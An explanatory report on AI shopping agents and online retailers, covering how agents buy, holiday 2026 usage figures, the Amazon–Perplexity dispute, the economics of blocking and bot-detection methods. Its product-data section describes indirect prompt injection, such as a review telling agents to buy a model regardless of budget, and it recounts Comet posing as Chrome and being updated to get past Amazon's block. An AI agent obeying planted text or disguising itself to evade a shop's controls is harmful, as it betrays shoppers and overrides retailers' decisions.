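# AI shopping agents and online retailers: blocking, access terms and poisoned product data

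## How an AI agent shops online

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for, compares or buys goods on a person's behalf. The agent makes its choices with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The developer connects the model to ordinary software that opens web pages, fills in forms and pays. Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies now offer such agents to the public. Some online shops accept them and others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026).

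Retailers also have their own shopping assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky. These work inside one company's shop with its consent, so disputes over access concern outside agents.

### Who controls what

A purchase through an agent involves up to four parties. The shopper sets the task and the spending limit, and owns the card and any account at the shop. The agent developer, a company such as Meta, OpenAI, Google or Perplexity, picks the model and writes its standing instructions. It also decides where the software runs, how it identifies itself to shops and when it must ask for approval. The retailer runs the online shop. It controls the page layout, the order of search results, the checkout and the terms, and it can turn a visitor away or close an account. Many large shops are also marketplaces, where other businesses sell. These third-party sellers control only the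 title, description, pictures and price in their own listings.

Software such as an AI agent cannot enter into a contract under English law, according to *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A sale an agent makes therefore binds the shopper only if the agent acted within the authority that the shopper gave it or led the shop to believe it had.

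### Buying a kettle through the shop's ordinary pages

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to find and buy an electric kettle for under $40. A browser agent does this on the same web pages a person would use. It opens the shop's site, types "electric kettle" into the search box, sets the price filter, opens a few results and puts one in the basket. After each step, the software running the agent gives the model a new view of the page, either a screenshot or the text and buttons taken from the page's code. The model returns the next action, such as a click or typed text. This loop continues until the order goes through or the agent stops to ask the shopper for approval. The agent reads whatever a person could see on those pages, including advertisements and reviews, and sometimes also text in the code that no person would see.

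Products differ in whose computer sends the requests. Some browser agents run on the shopper's laptop, so the shop receives requests from the shopper's home internet address, along with the cookies (small files that keep a visitor logged in) from an existing session. Others run a browser on the developer's servers, so their requests come from a data centre.

An agent usually uses the shopper's account at the shop or checks out as a guest in the shopper's name. It pays with a card the shop has on file or one from a digital wallet, such as Link, which the payments company Stripe offers for this purpose. Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* in October that Link powered about 200 agents, and that Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and an assistant called Instinct were among those using it to make purchases.

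The retailer can see each page the agent opens, the timing of its clicks and any order it places under a customer's name. It may have no direct sign that software placed the order. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns this kind of agent.

### Asking a chatbot that has already read the shop

A chatbot can recommend a kettle without operating the shop's pages. AI companies run crawlers, programs that fetch public web pages in bulk and keep copies. Retailers and sellers also send AI companies product feeds, which are files with one entry per item that includes its title, price, stock, picture and web link. When a shopper asks for a kettle under $40, the chatbot's software looks up matching entries, sometimes fetches a new copy of a page or two, and passes the results to the model, which writes a short answer with a few suggestions and links.

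In this case, all the chatbot's requests come from the developer's servers. The chatbot needs neither a shop login nor a card, because the shopper follows a link and pays on the shop's site, so the retailer sees little of the process. It may notice a crawler fetching the kettle page days before any shopper asks about kettles. If the shopper later clicks the link, the retailer sees a visitor arriving from the chatbot. If the shopper reads the answer and buys elsewhere, the retailer never learns that its kettle was among the options. Stored copies also go out of date, so a kettle that cost $38 when the crawler fetched the page may cost $44 when the shopper arrives.

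### Ordering through an interface built for agents

An agent interface is a channel that a retailer builds for software. The agent sends a structured query, such as one for kettles that are in stock and cost at most 40 dollars, and gets back a list of labelled fields instead of the web page a browser agent would get. Reviews and advertisements appear only if the retailer includes them. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol are published specifications for purchases made this way, and Walmart has its own channel, called Agent Gateway.

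Requests normally go from the developer's servers to a web address that the retailer has set aside for them, with a credential that identifies the developer. The retailer therefore knows which company's agent is making the request, and can limit what that agent may do or cut it off without affecting anyone else. The shopper may link an existing account or buy as a guest. Payment often works through a token, which replaces the card number and is valid only for that order. The retailer sees the query, the order and the delivery address, but not the shopper's comparison of its product with others, because that happens in the developer's app.

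An interface doesn't have to include payment. According to Pinsent Masons, Carrefour lets ChatGPT search its live catalogue, check stock and fill a grocery basket, but the shopper then pays on Carrefour's existing website. The live catalogue gives the agent current prices.

### The rules a shop sets for its visitors

A website can publish a file named robots.txt that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. A shop might use it to allow every crawler on its kettle pages, disallow all of them from its checkout, and disallow one AI company's crawler from the whole site. A cooperative crawler reads the file first and follows it, but the file can't stop a program that ignores it. The convention was developed for crawlers, so it is debatable whether it covers an agent that fetches one page for one person.

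Each request for the kettle page also carries a user-agent string, a label that names the software making the request. A crawler's label usually includes its name, but a browser agent built on Chrome may send the same label as any other copy of Chrome. The sender writes the label, so it doesn't prove who the sender is.

Terms of use, by contrast, are a contract that the shop asks its visitors or account holders to accept. If the terms forbid automated access, a shopper who sends an agent to buy the kettle may break them without thinking about it. According to Pinsent Masons, many existing terms predate agents, and their restrictions on automated access can unintentionally prohibit or invalidate agents' purchases.

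### Product data, and instructions hidden in it

Product data is everything an agent reads about an item: the title, description, price, stock, images, ratings and reviews. It comes from several sources. For a kettle on a marketplace, the third-party seller supplies the description and images, earlier buyers write the reviews, and the retailer calculates the average rating. Any of these sources can mislead an agent. Poisoned product data is data that someone has written or altered to make an agent act against its user's interests, for example by stating a false capacity for the kettle or inventing reviews.

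Indirect prompt injection is a way of poisoning product data. An attacker places text where the agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a review of a kettle might contain a sentence telling shopping agents to buy that model whatever the user's budget. A human reader would find the sentence odd and ignore it.

Language models are vulnerable to this because they take in instructions and page content together. Before each step, the agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the shopper's request and the contents of the page into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes each new token from the whole sequence. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-built shop database, for instance, receives a customer's search term in a separate slot, and nothing typed there can run as a command.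 A language model has no such slot, so developers put markers around outside material and train the model to follow the user over the page. This helps, but the model only learns a tendency from examples, and unfamiliar wording can defeat it.

Shopping makes it harder to separate instructions from data, because an agent has to let listings affect its behaviour in order to choose a product. If a kettle's description gives the voltage as 220 and the shopper lives in the United States, that should change the agent's decision. A line telling buyers to order the filter separately is phrased as an instruction but is useful information. To distinguish such text from an injected command, the model has to judge who wrote it and whether the shopper would want it to affect the decision, often from the wording alone.

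The damage a prompt injection can do depends on the agent's access. A chatbot manipulated by an injection recommends a poor product, but the shopper can still check the page before paying. A browser agent logged in to the shopper's account may be able to place the order itself, and it can also reach the account's other data, such as saved addresses and past purchases.

### How much agents were buying in late 2026

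Figures on AI in shopping cover at least three things: research in a chatbot, visits that begin with a click on a chatbot's link, and orders that an agent places itself. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page on the Black Friday and Cyber Monday weekend, reports them separately, but many holiday reports do not. Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops, and most others that publish such figures also sell something to retailers. Each sees only part of the market.

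Shoppers mostly use AI for research. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) reported a survey by the company Impact in which 69% of US consumers planned to use AI in their holiday shopping, mostly to find deals, compare prices and summarise promotions. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. In Australia, 37% of 501 consumers surveyed by Salesforce said they had tried a personal AI agent, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*.

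Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, forecast that AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide between 24 and 30 November, or 21% of the total, as reported in 钛媒体's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元，AI及智能体将影响758亿美元销售* (2026). According to Forter, figures like this count a purchase if AI played any part in it, so they could include a kettle that someone bought unaided after asking a chatbot about kettles.

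The main source on referred visits is Adobe, which sells analytics and marketing software and draws on data from US retail sites. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic on Cyber Monday, measured by people clicking a link, rose 91% in a year and 1,373% in two. That implies a rise of about 670% the year before, so growth has slowed considerably. Visits from AI links ended in a purchase 72% more often than visits from other sources. Some of that gap is probably because people who have already compared products in a chatbot are closer to a decision. AI traffic also remains a small share of the total. Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain, using Similarweb's traffic data, in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

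Agents' own visits to shops grew faster. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reported in October that Cheq, which sells verification of shopping agents, had recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days after the release of Muse and Instinct. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the software vendor commercetools saw agent traffic quadruple month on month in the Black Friday period. Both figures measure traffic rather than purchases, and an agent may open dozens of pages while looking for a single product.

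Stripe can count completed agent purchases among the payments it handles. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reported that spending through agents on Black Friday was 95% higher than on the previous Friday, and that one in three of the shoppers involved had not used an agent to buy before. Over the holiday weekend, the spending reached 115 times its level of 1 September and an annual rate above $1 billion, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). A billion dollars a year is a little under $3 million a day, while US shoppers spent $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday alone, by Adobe's count. Stripe is one payment company among many, so the true total must be higher, but even ten times as much would be a fraction of one per cent of the Cyber Monday total.

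Agents still make many mistakes. In autumn 2026 the card network Visa, which has its own system for identifying agents to shops, sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

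Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season, though from a very low base. The average agent order in the 2026 season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Forter's breakdown by agent also shows how each one buys. It lists OpenAI twice because ChatGPT buys through a protocol, while ChatGPT Agent operates a browser.

| Agent | Share of agent orders, 23–29 November | Average order, September–November | Route to checkout |
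|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Shop's pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Shop's pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | Protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Shop's pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | Shop's pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Protocol |

In the week of 7 September, agents placed 15% of their orders through shops' ordinary pages and the rest through protocols. By the week of 23 November, the share placed through ordinary pages was 80%. Most of that shift came from agents that buy without any interface built for them, especially Muse, which Forter first detected on its network in the week of 21 September.

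## What retailers gain and lose when agents do the shopping

A shop earns the same margin on a kettle whether a person or an agent orders it, but a person's visit is worth more than that margin. Someone browsing for a kettle sees advertisements that other companies paid for, may add a descaler to the basket, and shows the shop which products interest them. An agent sent to buy one kettle gives the shop much less of this, but it may bring an order the shop would otherwise have missed.

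### Advertising and add-on sales

Advertisers paid Amazon $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $78.0 billion over the twelve months to September, according to Rijo's *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (2026). The total includes paid places in Amazon's search results, display advertising on other websites and commercials on Prime Video. Amazon doesn't publish the split, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money depends on people browsing its store.

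Amazon's advertising revenue is large compared with what it earns from retail. For the same quarter, Amazon (2026) reported a combined operating income of $10.3 billion on sales of $156 billion for its North American and international segments, which include everything except cloud computing. Advertising made up about 13% of those sales. If a little more than half of the advertising revenue is profit, the rest of the retail business loses money.

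Agents have not visibly reduced this income yet. Amazon's advertising growth fell from 26% in the second quarter to 12% in the third, excluding currency effects, but the company attributed the fall mainly to moving Prime Day, its yearly sales event, from July to June in most large countries. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts that outside agents were not the cause, according to *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026). Agents place so few orders that he is probably right, though they could reduce this income in later years.

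Add-on sales are harder to measure. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, said that retailers that pitch extra purchases to human visitors are likely to resist agents. Jassy said that US customers who use Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, spend 50% more per order than those who don't, but heavy spenders may simply be more likely to try it. Similarly, the orders that Forter recorded for outside agents may be large because people hand agents their more expensive purchases. Neither figure shows what the same shopper would have bought unaided.

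### Customer data, returns, fraud checks and commissions

Amazon uses each customer's browsing and purchase history to decide what to show them. When an agent does the browsing, the record mixes the shopper's tastes with the agent's search habits. The retailer may also lose the customer's attention for good if people come to think of the agent as the place to shop. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* lists the loss of customer relationships, alongside advertising, as a reason retailers are ambivalent. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jassy sees purchase history as an advantage for Amazon's own assistant, which already has it, along with the customer's address and payment details.

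An agent that misreads its instructions can order the wrong item, and the retailer then pays for the return. In Visa's tests, only 57% of agents' shopping trips succeeded, though some of the failed trips would have ended without an order to return. Returns are also harder when it is unclear who the customer is. In late 2024, Perplexity's Buy with Pro service placed orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Kaba (2025), writing to Perplexity as Amazon's lawyer in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, complained that buyers could have trouble returning those goods. He gave no figures for returns.

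Fraud checks become more expensive because legitimate agents resemble the automated software that criminals use to test stolen cards. Advertisers pay Amazon to show their ads to people, so Amazon also has to identify views generated by agents and exclude them from the bill. In its complaint against Perplexity, Amazon presents the new detection systems this requires as a cost of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent (quoted in Ryan, *Should Amazon Be Banning AI Shopping Agents From its Platform?*).

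An agent developer can also ask for a commission on the orders it brings. A 2% commission on a $40 kettle would be 80 cents, more than a quarter of the shop's margin if that margin is $3. The developer's bargaining power would grow with its share of the shop's orders, so a retailer that admits agents for free today may have to pay commission later.

### New orders, and shoppers who go elsewhere

In return, agents bring customers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse since early September, and that more than a quarter of those using it had shopped with it. Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify, whose software runs many independent shops, have welcomed Muse. A Muse user who can't buy a kettle at Amazon can therefore get one elsewhere with no extra work.

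Amazon was already losing ground as the place where people start looking for products. In a February 2026 survey reported in Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, 71% of US online adults had searched for products on Google in the past month and 54% on Amazon, with ChatGPT third. A few years earlier, people had been more likely to start on Amazon than on Google.

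Jassy replies that few customers shop through outside agents, because the experience is "still not great, nor more convenient" than going to the retailer directly. He still expects Amazon to work with such agents eventually, while Alexa for Shopping remains the main agent people use in its shop. By Amazon's count, more than 400 million customers used that assistant in the past year. This is far more than Muse has, but the figure includes people who only asked a question about a product.

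### Perplexity's accusation and Amazon's reply

Perplexity says Amazon blocks agents to protect its advertising. In a November 2025 blog post, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it argued that Amazon should welcome easier shopping but was "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results" and upsells. Perplexity later told the court that Amazon had sued because agents "don't have eyeballs" for advertisements and can't be persuaded to buy more.

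Amazon replied with objections about security, accuracy and service. Kaba cited published research in which attackers tricked Comet into leaking data and entering phishing sites. He added that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. Perplexity says that Comet stores a shopper's login only on the shopper's device. That would limit the harm from a breach at Perplexity, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from using injected instructions to misuse an account that is already open. Kaba also wrote that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't offer to add items to a delivery already being prepared.

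Jassy complained in 2025 that outside agents had no access to a customer's shopping history and that their prices were "often wrong", according to Customer Experience Dive. Wrong prices are mostly a problem for chatbots that work from stored copies of pages. An agent logged in to Amazon sees the live price, so the complaint about prices applies less to Comet. Inaccuracy is also a reason to give agents better data, which a retailer can do only if it works with them.

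Both accounts could be true. The security weaknesses were real, and Amazon would have reason to worry about them even if it sold no advertising. But Walmart and Best Buy face similar dangers and have given Muse access, so security alone doesn't explain why Amazon refuses. Amazon also mentions advertising in its complaint, but only the need to bill advertisers correctly.

### When blocking pays: a worked illustration

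A simple calculation shows how advertising affects whether a shop should block agents. Suppose the shop earns a margin *m* on each order. A human order also brings in advertising income *a*, while an agent order brings in none and adds a cost *c* for fraud checks, returns and similar expenses. If the shop blocks agents, a share *s* of the people who use them buy elsewhere, and the rest place the order themselves.

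For each agent user, admitting the agent earns *m* − *c*. Blocking it earns *m* + *a* from those who stay and nothing from those who leave. Blocking therefore pays when

(1 − *s*)(*m* + *a*) > *m* − *c*

or, rearranged, when *s* is below (*a* + *c*) / (*m* + *a*).

In an invented example, a retailer earns a $3 margin on every order and another $2 from advertising on orders placed without an agent, while each agent order costs it an extra $0.50. Blocking agents is then more profitable as long as fewer than 50% of agent users would leave. If advertising brings in only $0.20 per order, the limit drops to about 22%. A retailer with no advertising and no extra costs can only lose orders by blocking.

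The formula doesn't include the number of agent users, so the right decision is the same whether agents are rare or common. If they are rare, as Jassy says, a wrong decision loses the retailer little money.

The formula leaves out new customers. Suppose that for every four existing customers who send an agent, admitting agents also brings one order from someone who would never have visited the shop. Each existing customer who sends an agent is then worth 1.25 × (*m* − *c*), which makes blocking less attractive. A commission raises *c*, which makes blocking more attractive.

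| Highest share of agent users who can leave before blocking stops paying | Advertising income of $2.00 per human order | Advertising income of $0.20 per human order |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 50% | 22% |
| With a commission of $0.80 per agent order | 66% | 47% |
| With one new order for every four existing agent users | 38% | 2% |

A shopper who leaves because a retailer blocked their agent from buying a kettle may take their other purchases elsewhere too, so blocking can cost the retailer more than one order. But admitting agents may lead people who now browse the site themselves to stop doing so, and the retailer then loses advertising income on orders it would have had anyway. The share of shoppers who leave also depends on whether rivals block agents, because a shopper would gain little by switching if every large shop did.

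Walmart sells advertising yet still admits agents, perhaps because it expects to earn advertising income from them as well. Walmart (2025) described plans for advertising tailored to agents, and for writing product information so that agents can find it. If advertisers paid $1 per agent order in the high-advertising case above, blocking would be worthwhile only if fewer than 30% of agent users left, rather than fewer than 50%. It is uncertain whether advertisers will pay, since an agent that favours a sponsored kettle over a better one is failing its user.

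Walmart has also been selective about the kind of access it gives. It first let people buy its goods inside ChatGPT, then decided to run its own assistant, Sparky, there instead, and by March 2026 it was phasing out the earlier checkout, as Ryan reported. Through Sparky, Walmart can still suggest a descaler to someone buying a kettle. Walmart also has more to gain from letting agents in while Amazon keeps them out, because some of the shoppers Amazon turns away will end up at Walmart.

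So having advertising to protect doesn't by itself lead a retailer to block. The inequality fits Walmart only under assumptions about its advertising and new customers that outsiders can't check. Amazon, which blocked Muse in September, is better placed to measure the missing number because it can see whether customers who used to send Muse now order for themselves or not at all.

### Why blocking rewards disguise

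The calculation so far applies when the retailer can tell which visitors are agents. Often the retailer can tell only if the agent identifies itself, and the agent's developer decides whether it will. In those cases, the retailer's and the developer's best choices depend on each other.

Suppose the high-advertising shop would lose 30% of agent users if it blocked their agents. Blocking an agent that declares itself then earns the shop 70% of $5, or $3.50, compared with $2.50 for admitting it. Suppose also that the developer earns $1 per order and pays $0.40 to disguise the agent, and that the disguise always works. A disguised order costs the shop $1.50 to handle instead of $0.50, because staff have to trace the traffic and remove it from advertisers' bills.

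| | Shop admits declared agents | Shop blocks declared agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent declares itself | Shop $2.50, developer $1.00 | Shop $3.50, developer $0 |
| Agent disguises itself | Shop $1.50, developer $0.60 | Shop $1.50, developer $0.60 |

If the shop blocks agents, a developer that declares its agent earns nothing, so it does better to disguise it. The developer does better to declare if the shop admits agents, because disguise costs 40 cents and gains nothing. Both sides earn more under open admission, where the shop gets $2.50 and the developer $1.00, than under blocking with disguise, where they get $1.50 and $0.60. But open admission is unstable here, because the shop can earn another dollar by blocking an agent once it declares itself. A developer that foresees this will not declare its agent.

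The low-advertising shop doesn't have this problem. With *a* at $0.20, it earns $2.50 by admitting a declared agent and $2.24 by blocking it, so it has no reason to reverse its policy of admitting them.

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity followed the bad path, at least as Kaba described it. Perplexity stopped Buy with Pro in 2024 and agreed to keep agents out of Amazon's shop until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Perplexity's agent, Comet, in its shop, presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. Amazon's letter demanded that Perplexity identify Comet and respect whatever Amazon then decided about agents. For Perplexity, accepting both demands meant letting Amazon shut Comet out. Perplexity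 also argues that an agent acts for its user, and that companies have no right to discriminate against people based on which AI they choose.

Better detection and legal penalties could both change the outcome by making disguise less attractive to developers. With the figures above, a developer gives up on disguise once the shop catches more than 60% of disguised agents. The appeals court ruling of August 2026 in Perplexity's favour, reported by the Knight First Amendment Institute, weakened the threat of legal penalties for now. Both changes would let a shop that wants to block agents do so successfully and get the $3.50 it was after, so neither would lead it to admit agents openly.

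Open admission requires either a change in what the shop earns from it or a promise the shop has reason to keep. Advertising aimed at agents, or a payment from the developer, would make admission more profitable. Blocking also loses the shop more sales when rivals admit agents, because shoppers can go elsewhere. A contract can set out what a declared agent may do and how much notice the shop must give before cutting it off. Repeated dealing gives the shop a further reason to keep its promise. If the developer can disguise its agents again after the shop breaks that promise, the shop gains a dollar per order for a short time by blocking, then loses a dollar per order for as long as the disguise lasts.

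According to The Information, many websites blocked the browser agents that OpenAI and Google released in 2025, and the agents that got through struggled to shop accurately. OpenAI then turned to exchanging product and order data directly with retailers. It removed Instant Checkout from ChatGPT in March 2026, and by late November browser agents were placing most of the agent orders that Forter counted. Many of those orders came from Muse, which Meta has openly offered to retailers. "We'll work with folks on the terms that makes sense for them," Zuckerberg said. Amazon blocked Muse anyway, citing concerns about security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*).

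### Amazon's own agent in other companies' shops

Amazon also sends an agent to other retailers' websites. In 2025 it began testing Shop Direct, which expands its search results to include products Amazon doesn't sell, with links to the shops that do. Some of these products also have a Buy for Me button. If a customer presses it, Amazon's agent places the order on the other shop's website.

Early in 2026, owners of small online shops found their goods listed on Amazon and objected that Amazon hadn't asked them. Some told The Information that they thought Amazon was using bots to copy their listings, and that it sometimes showed customers outdated product details. A small shop can then receive an order for a kettle it no longer stocks, and have to refund a disappointed customer it has never dealt with. Amazon said the feature was an experiment to help sellers reach new customers, and that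 any shop could opt out.

By the arithmetic above, many of these shops should have welcomed the agent, because a small shop with little or no advertising income gains from almost any extra order. But the owners complained about consent and accuracy, and Amazon's complaints about Comet are similar.

Whether Amazon applied a double standard depends on which of its own statements it is judged by. In its public reply to Perplexity, Amazon wrote that apps which make purchases for customers should "operate openly" and respect each business's choice about taking part. Amazon's opt-out partly meets that standard because a shop that objects can leave, whereas Perplexity, by Amazon's account, continued after Amazon had refused several times. Amazon also objected to Comet's use of customers' password-protected accounts, while the shops' complaint was about their public listings.

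Yet a shop can't decide whether to participate in something it hasn't heard of, and an opt-out leaves the owner to discover the listing and ask Amazon to remove it. Kaba's letter also set a stricter rule than the public statement. He objected that Perplexity had sent agents into Amazon's shop "without informing, much less reaching agreement with, Amazon ahead of time". The shop owners said Amazon had done the same to them. The charge of a double standard therefore holds under the rule in the letter. It is weaker under the public statement, where it holds for the period before a shop learned of its listing but mostly not after Amazon honoured a request to leave.

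Other retailers have since treated Amazon's agent much as Amazon treats Perplexity's. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred "buy-for-me agents" that place orders without human review unless eBay has given permission. EMARKETER interprets the ban as covering both Amazon's and Perplexity's tools.

On 11 March Amazon began accepting product feeds for Shop Direct, which let shops send their own listings with current prices and stock. A shop that supplies a feed has agreed to take part, and its data should be more accurate than data copied from a page. The feeds don't settle what happens to shops that have sent nothing. In November, *Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026) still listed data rights and merchants' control among the programme's open questions.

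## How retailers detect and block agents

A retailer that wants to block agents first has to tell them apart from its customers. No single check does this reliably, so large shops run several, from the first page request until after the order. Shops built most of these checks before AI agents existed, to stop scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk), card thieves and bots that buy up scarce goods, but the checks now affect agents too.

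The shop, or a security company working for it, usually combines the results of its checks into a score. Visitors who look human get the page, and those who look automated get an error message or, at some sites, a false page. Visitors whose scores fall in between face a further test.

### robots.txt and Amazon's additions in 2025

A crawler is supposed to leave a shop's site if the robots.txt file excludes it, but compliance depends on the crawler. The shop receives no signal at this stage and does not block any visitors.

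Amazon added rules against AI crawlers to its robots.txt file in stages. By about July 2025 it had added rules against crawlers from Anthropic's Claude, Perplexity and Google's browser agent, Project Mariner, according to Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*. That article, first published by Modern Retail (2025) on 21 August, also reported rules against six more crawlers, from companies including Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral. On 21 November, Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) reported rules against two from OpenAI, ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot. The August and November dates are when the reports appeared, so Amazon may have made those changes somewhat earlier.

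Amazon had already excluded GPTBot, which collects text for training OpenAI's models. In November it added two programs whose exclusion affects shoppers more directly. ChatGPT-User fetches a live page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and OAI-SearchBot supplies OpenAI's search engine. These programs help answer about 50 million shopping questions a day, according to an OpenAI working paper cited by Modern Retail. If both obey the file, someone who asks ChatGPT for a kettle may not be told about Amazon's kettles, or may get an old price from another site. Amazon's chief executive has complained that outside agents quote wrong prices, and excluding these programs makes such errors more likely.

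Robots.txt has no effect on pages that a crawler has already copied. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst who first noticed both the August and November changes, thought it was too late to keep Amazon's data out of AI training. The file also does little to stop browser agents, because an ordinary browser never reads it and an agent working in a shopper's own browser has no technical need to. It does give public notice that the shop objects. Walmart and eBay had not added any rules against AI bots when Modern Retail checked their files in August 2025.

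### User-agent strings and network addresses

A shop can enforce a rule by checking each request before sending the page. The simplest check compares the name in the request's user-agent string with a list of unwanted names. Since senders can put any name there, the server also checks the network address. Some AI companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a request that carries a crawler's name but comes from another address is probably fake. Shops also keep lists of data-centre addresses, which few people browse from, and limit how many pages one address may request per minute.

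A crawler that fetches 100,000 product pages in a night stands out whatever user-agent string (the text that identifies a browser to a website) it sends. An agent on a shopper's laptop may request only a few dozen pages, from the shopper's home address and with the same user-agent string as Chrome. If the shop blocks that address, it also blocks the shopper and everyone else in the household. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon's lawsuit accuses Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet, an agent of this kind, was shopping for a real person.

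Rules based on IP addresses also block people by mistake. A virtual private network, which routes a person's traffic through another company's servers, can make a shopper at home appear to be in a data centre. Mobile networks and large offices put many people behind one address, so a single scraper using that address can get all of them blocked.

When agents run on a developer's servers, thousands of shoppers may share a few IP addresses. If one of them tests stolen cards, the shop has to tolerate it or block the others too. Cloudflare, which sells bot detection, says that most of the problems agents cause fall on websites, because they see the agent but never the person behind it (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). A code called a Hashed User ID now lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the others.

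### Browser fingerprints

Once a page opens, a script in it can read details of the browser and computer, such as the screen size, time zone, fonts and graphics hardware. Together these details form a fingerprint, which is often distinctive enough to recognise the same device on a later visit. The detection system looks for contradictions, such as a browser labelled as running on a Windows laptop but with the fonts of a Linux server. It also looks for repetition, because a thousand visitors with exactly the same fingerprint are probably copies of one virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a server. These checks raise or lower the visitor's score.

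Simple crawlers often fail this check because they download pages without running the scripts. An agent on the shopper's own machine is much harder to catch, since the hardware, fonts and time zone are the shopper's. The shop then has to find a trace of the agent software itself, which the developer can remove in an update.

The fingerprinting script examines every visitor's device to find the few that software is controlling, so all visitors lose some privacy. It also works against people who try to protect their privacy, because a browser that hides or alters these details looks suspicious.

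### Behaviour on the page

Shops can also record how a visitor uses a page, including the path of the pointer, the rhythm of typing and the pause before each click. A browser agent often has distinctive timing because it has to wait for the model after each step. It might repeatedly pause for several seconds, then click the exact centre of a button without first moving the pointer. The detection system compares this behaviour with past visits by people and known bots, and adjusts the score. Visitors who seem suspicious may get slower pages or a challenge.

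Systems that compare visitors' behavior get plenty of evidence from crawlers, which open thousands of pages and never put anything in a basket. An agent looking for one kettle may finish before the system has enough evidence to identify it. When the agent runs on the shopper's own machine, the record can also mix its activity with the shopper's. For example, the shopper may log in and look at a few kettles before asking the agent to find a cheaper one.

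Some human customers show the same signs as software. People who navigate by keyboard or use a screen reader make few pointer movements, and a password manager fills in a form instantly. A retailer that relies heavily on these signs will turn away disabled customers.

### Human-verification challenges

When the score is uncertain, the shop can test whether a person is present, usually with a CAPTCHA. The visitor ticks a box or picks out certain pictures while a script records how they do it. A visitor who passes can normally continue for some time without another test. The tests slow shoppers down, and some give up on the purchase. Picture puzzles also exclude blind customers unless the shop offers an alternative.

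A CAPTCHA stops a basic crawler, but models that can interpret images have made the puzzles less effective. If an agent runs on the shopper's machine, the shopper can also solve the puzzle and hand the browser back to the agent. The CAPTCHA has then correctly detected a person, but the agent may go on to choose the product without that person's involvement.

Challenges also stop agents that the retailer has agreed to admit. According to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article, agents have met human-verification prompts even at Walmart, a Meta partner. A deal doesn't help if the retailer's bot filter can't recognise the partner's agent. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) reported a growing number of complaints from early users whose agents are removed from a site at the last moment.

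### Login, checkout and account penalties

At checkout the shop also has the account, the delivery address and the card. It can compare the order with the customer's earlier ones and approve it if the device, place and amount look familiar. Otherwise it can send the customer a one-time code, limit the quantity, hold the order for staff to review, or cancel it. People who are travelling or sending a gift run into the same checks, as do new customers, who have no earlier orders to compare.

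Crawlers seldom reach login or checkout because they have no account. For agents, whose computer they run on matters most at this stage. An agent on a developer's server logs in from a device and location new to the account, much as a thief with a stolen password would. An agent in the shopper's own browser uses a session that is already open, so the shop sees a familiar device and a card it has charged before.

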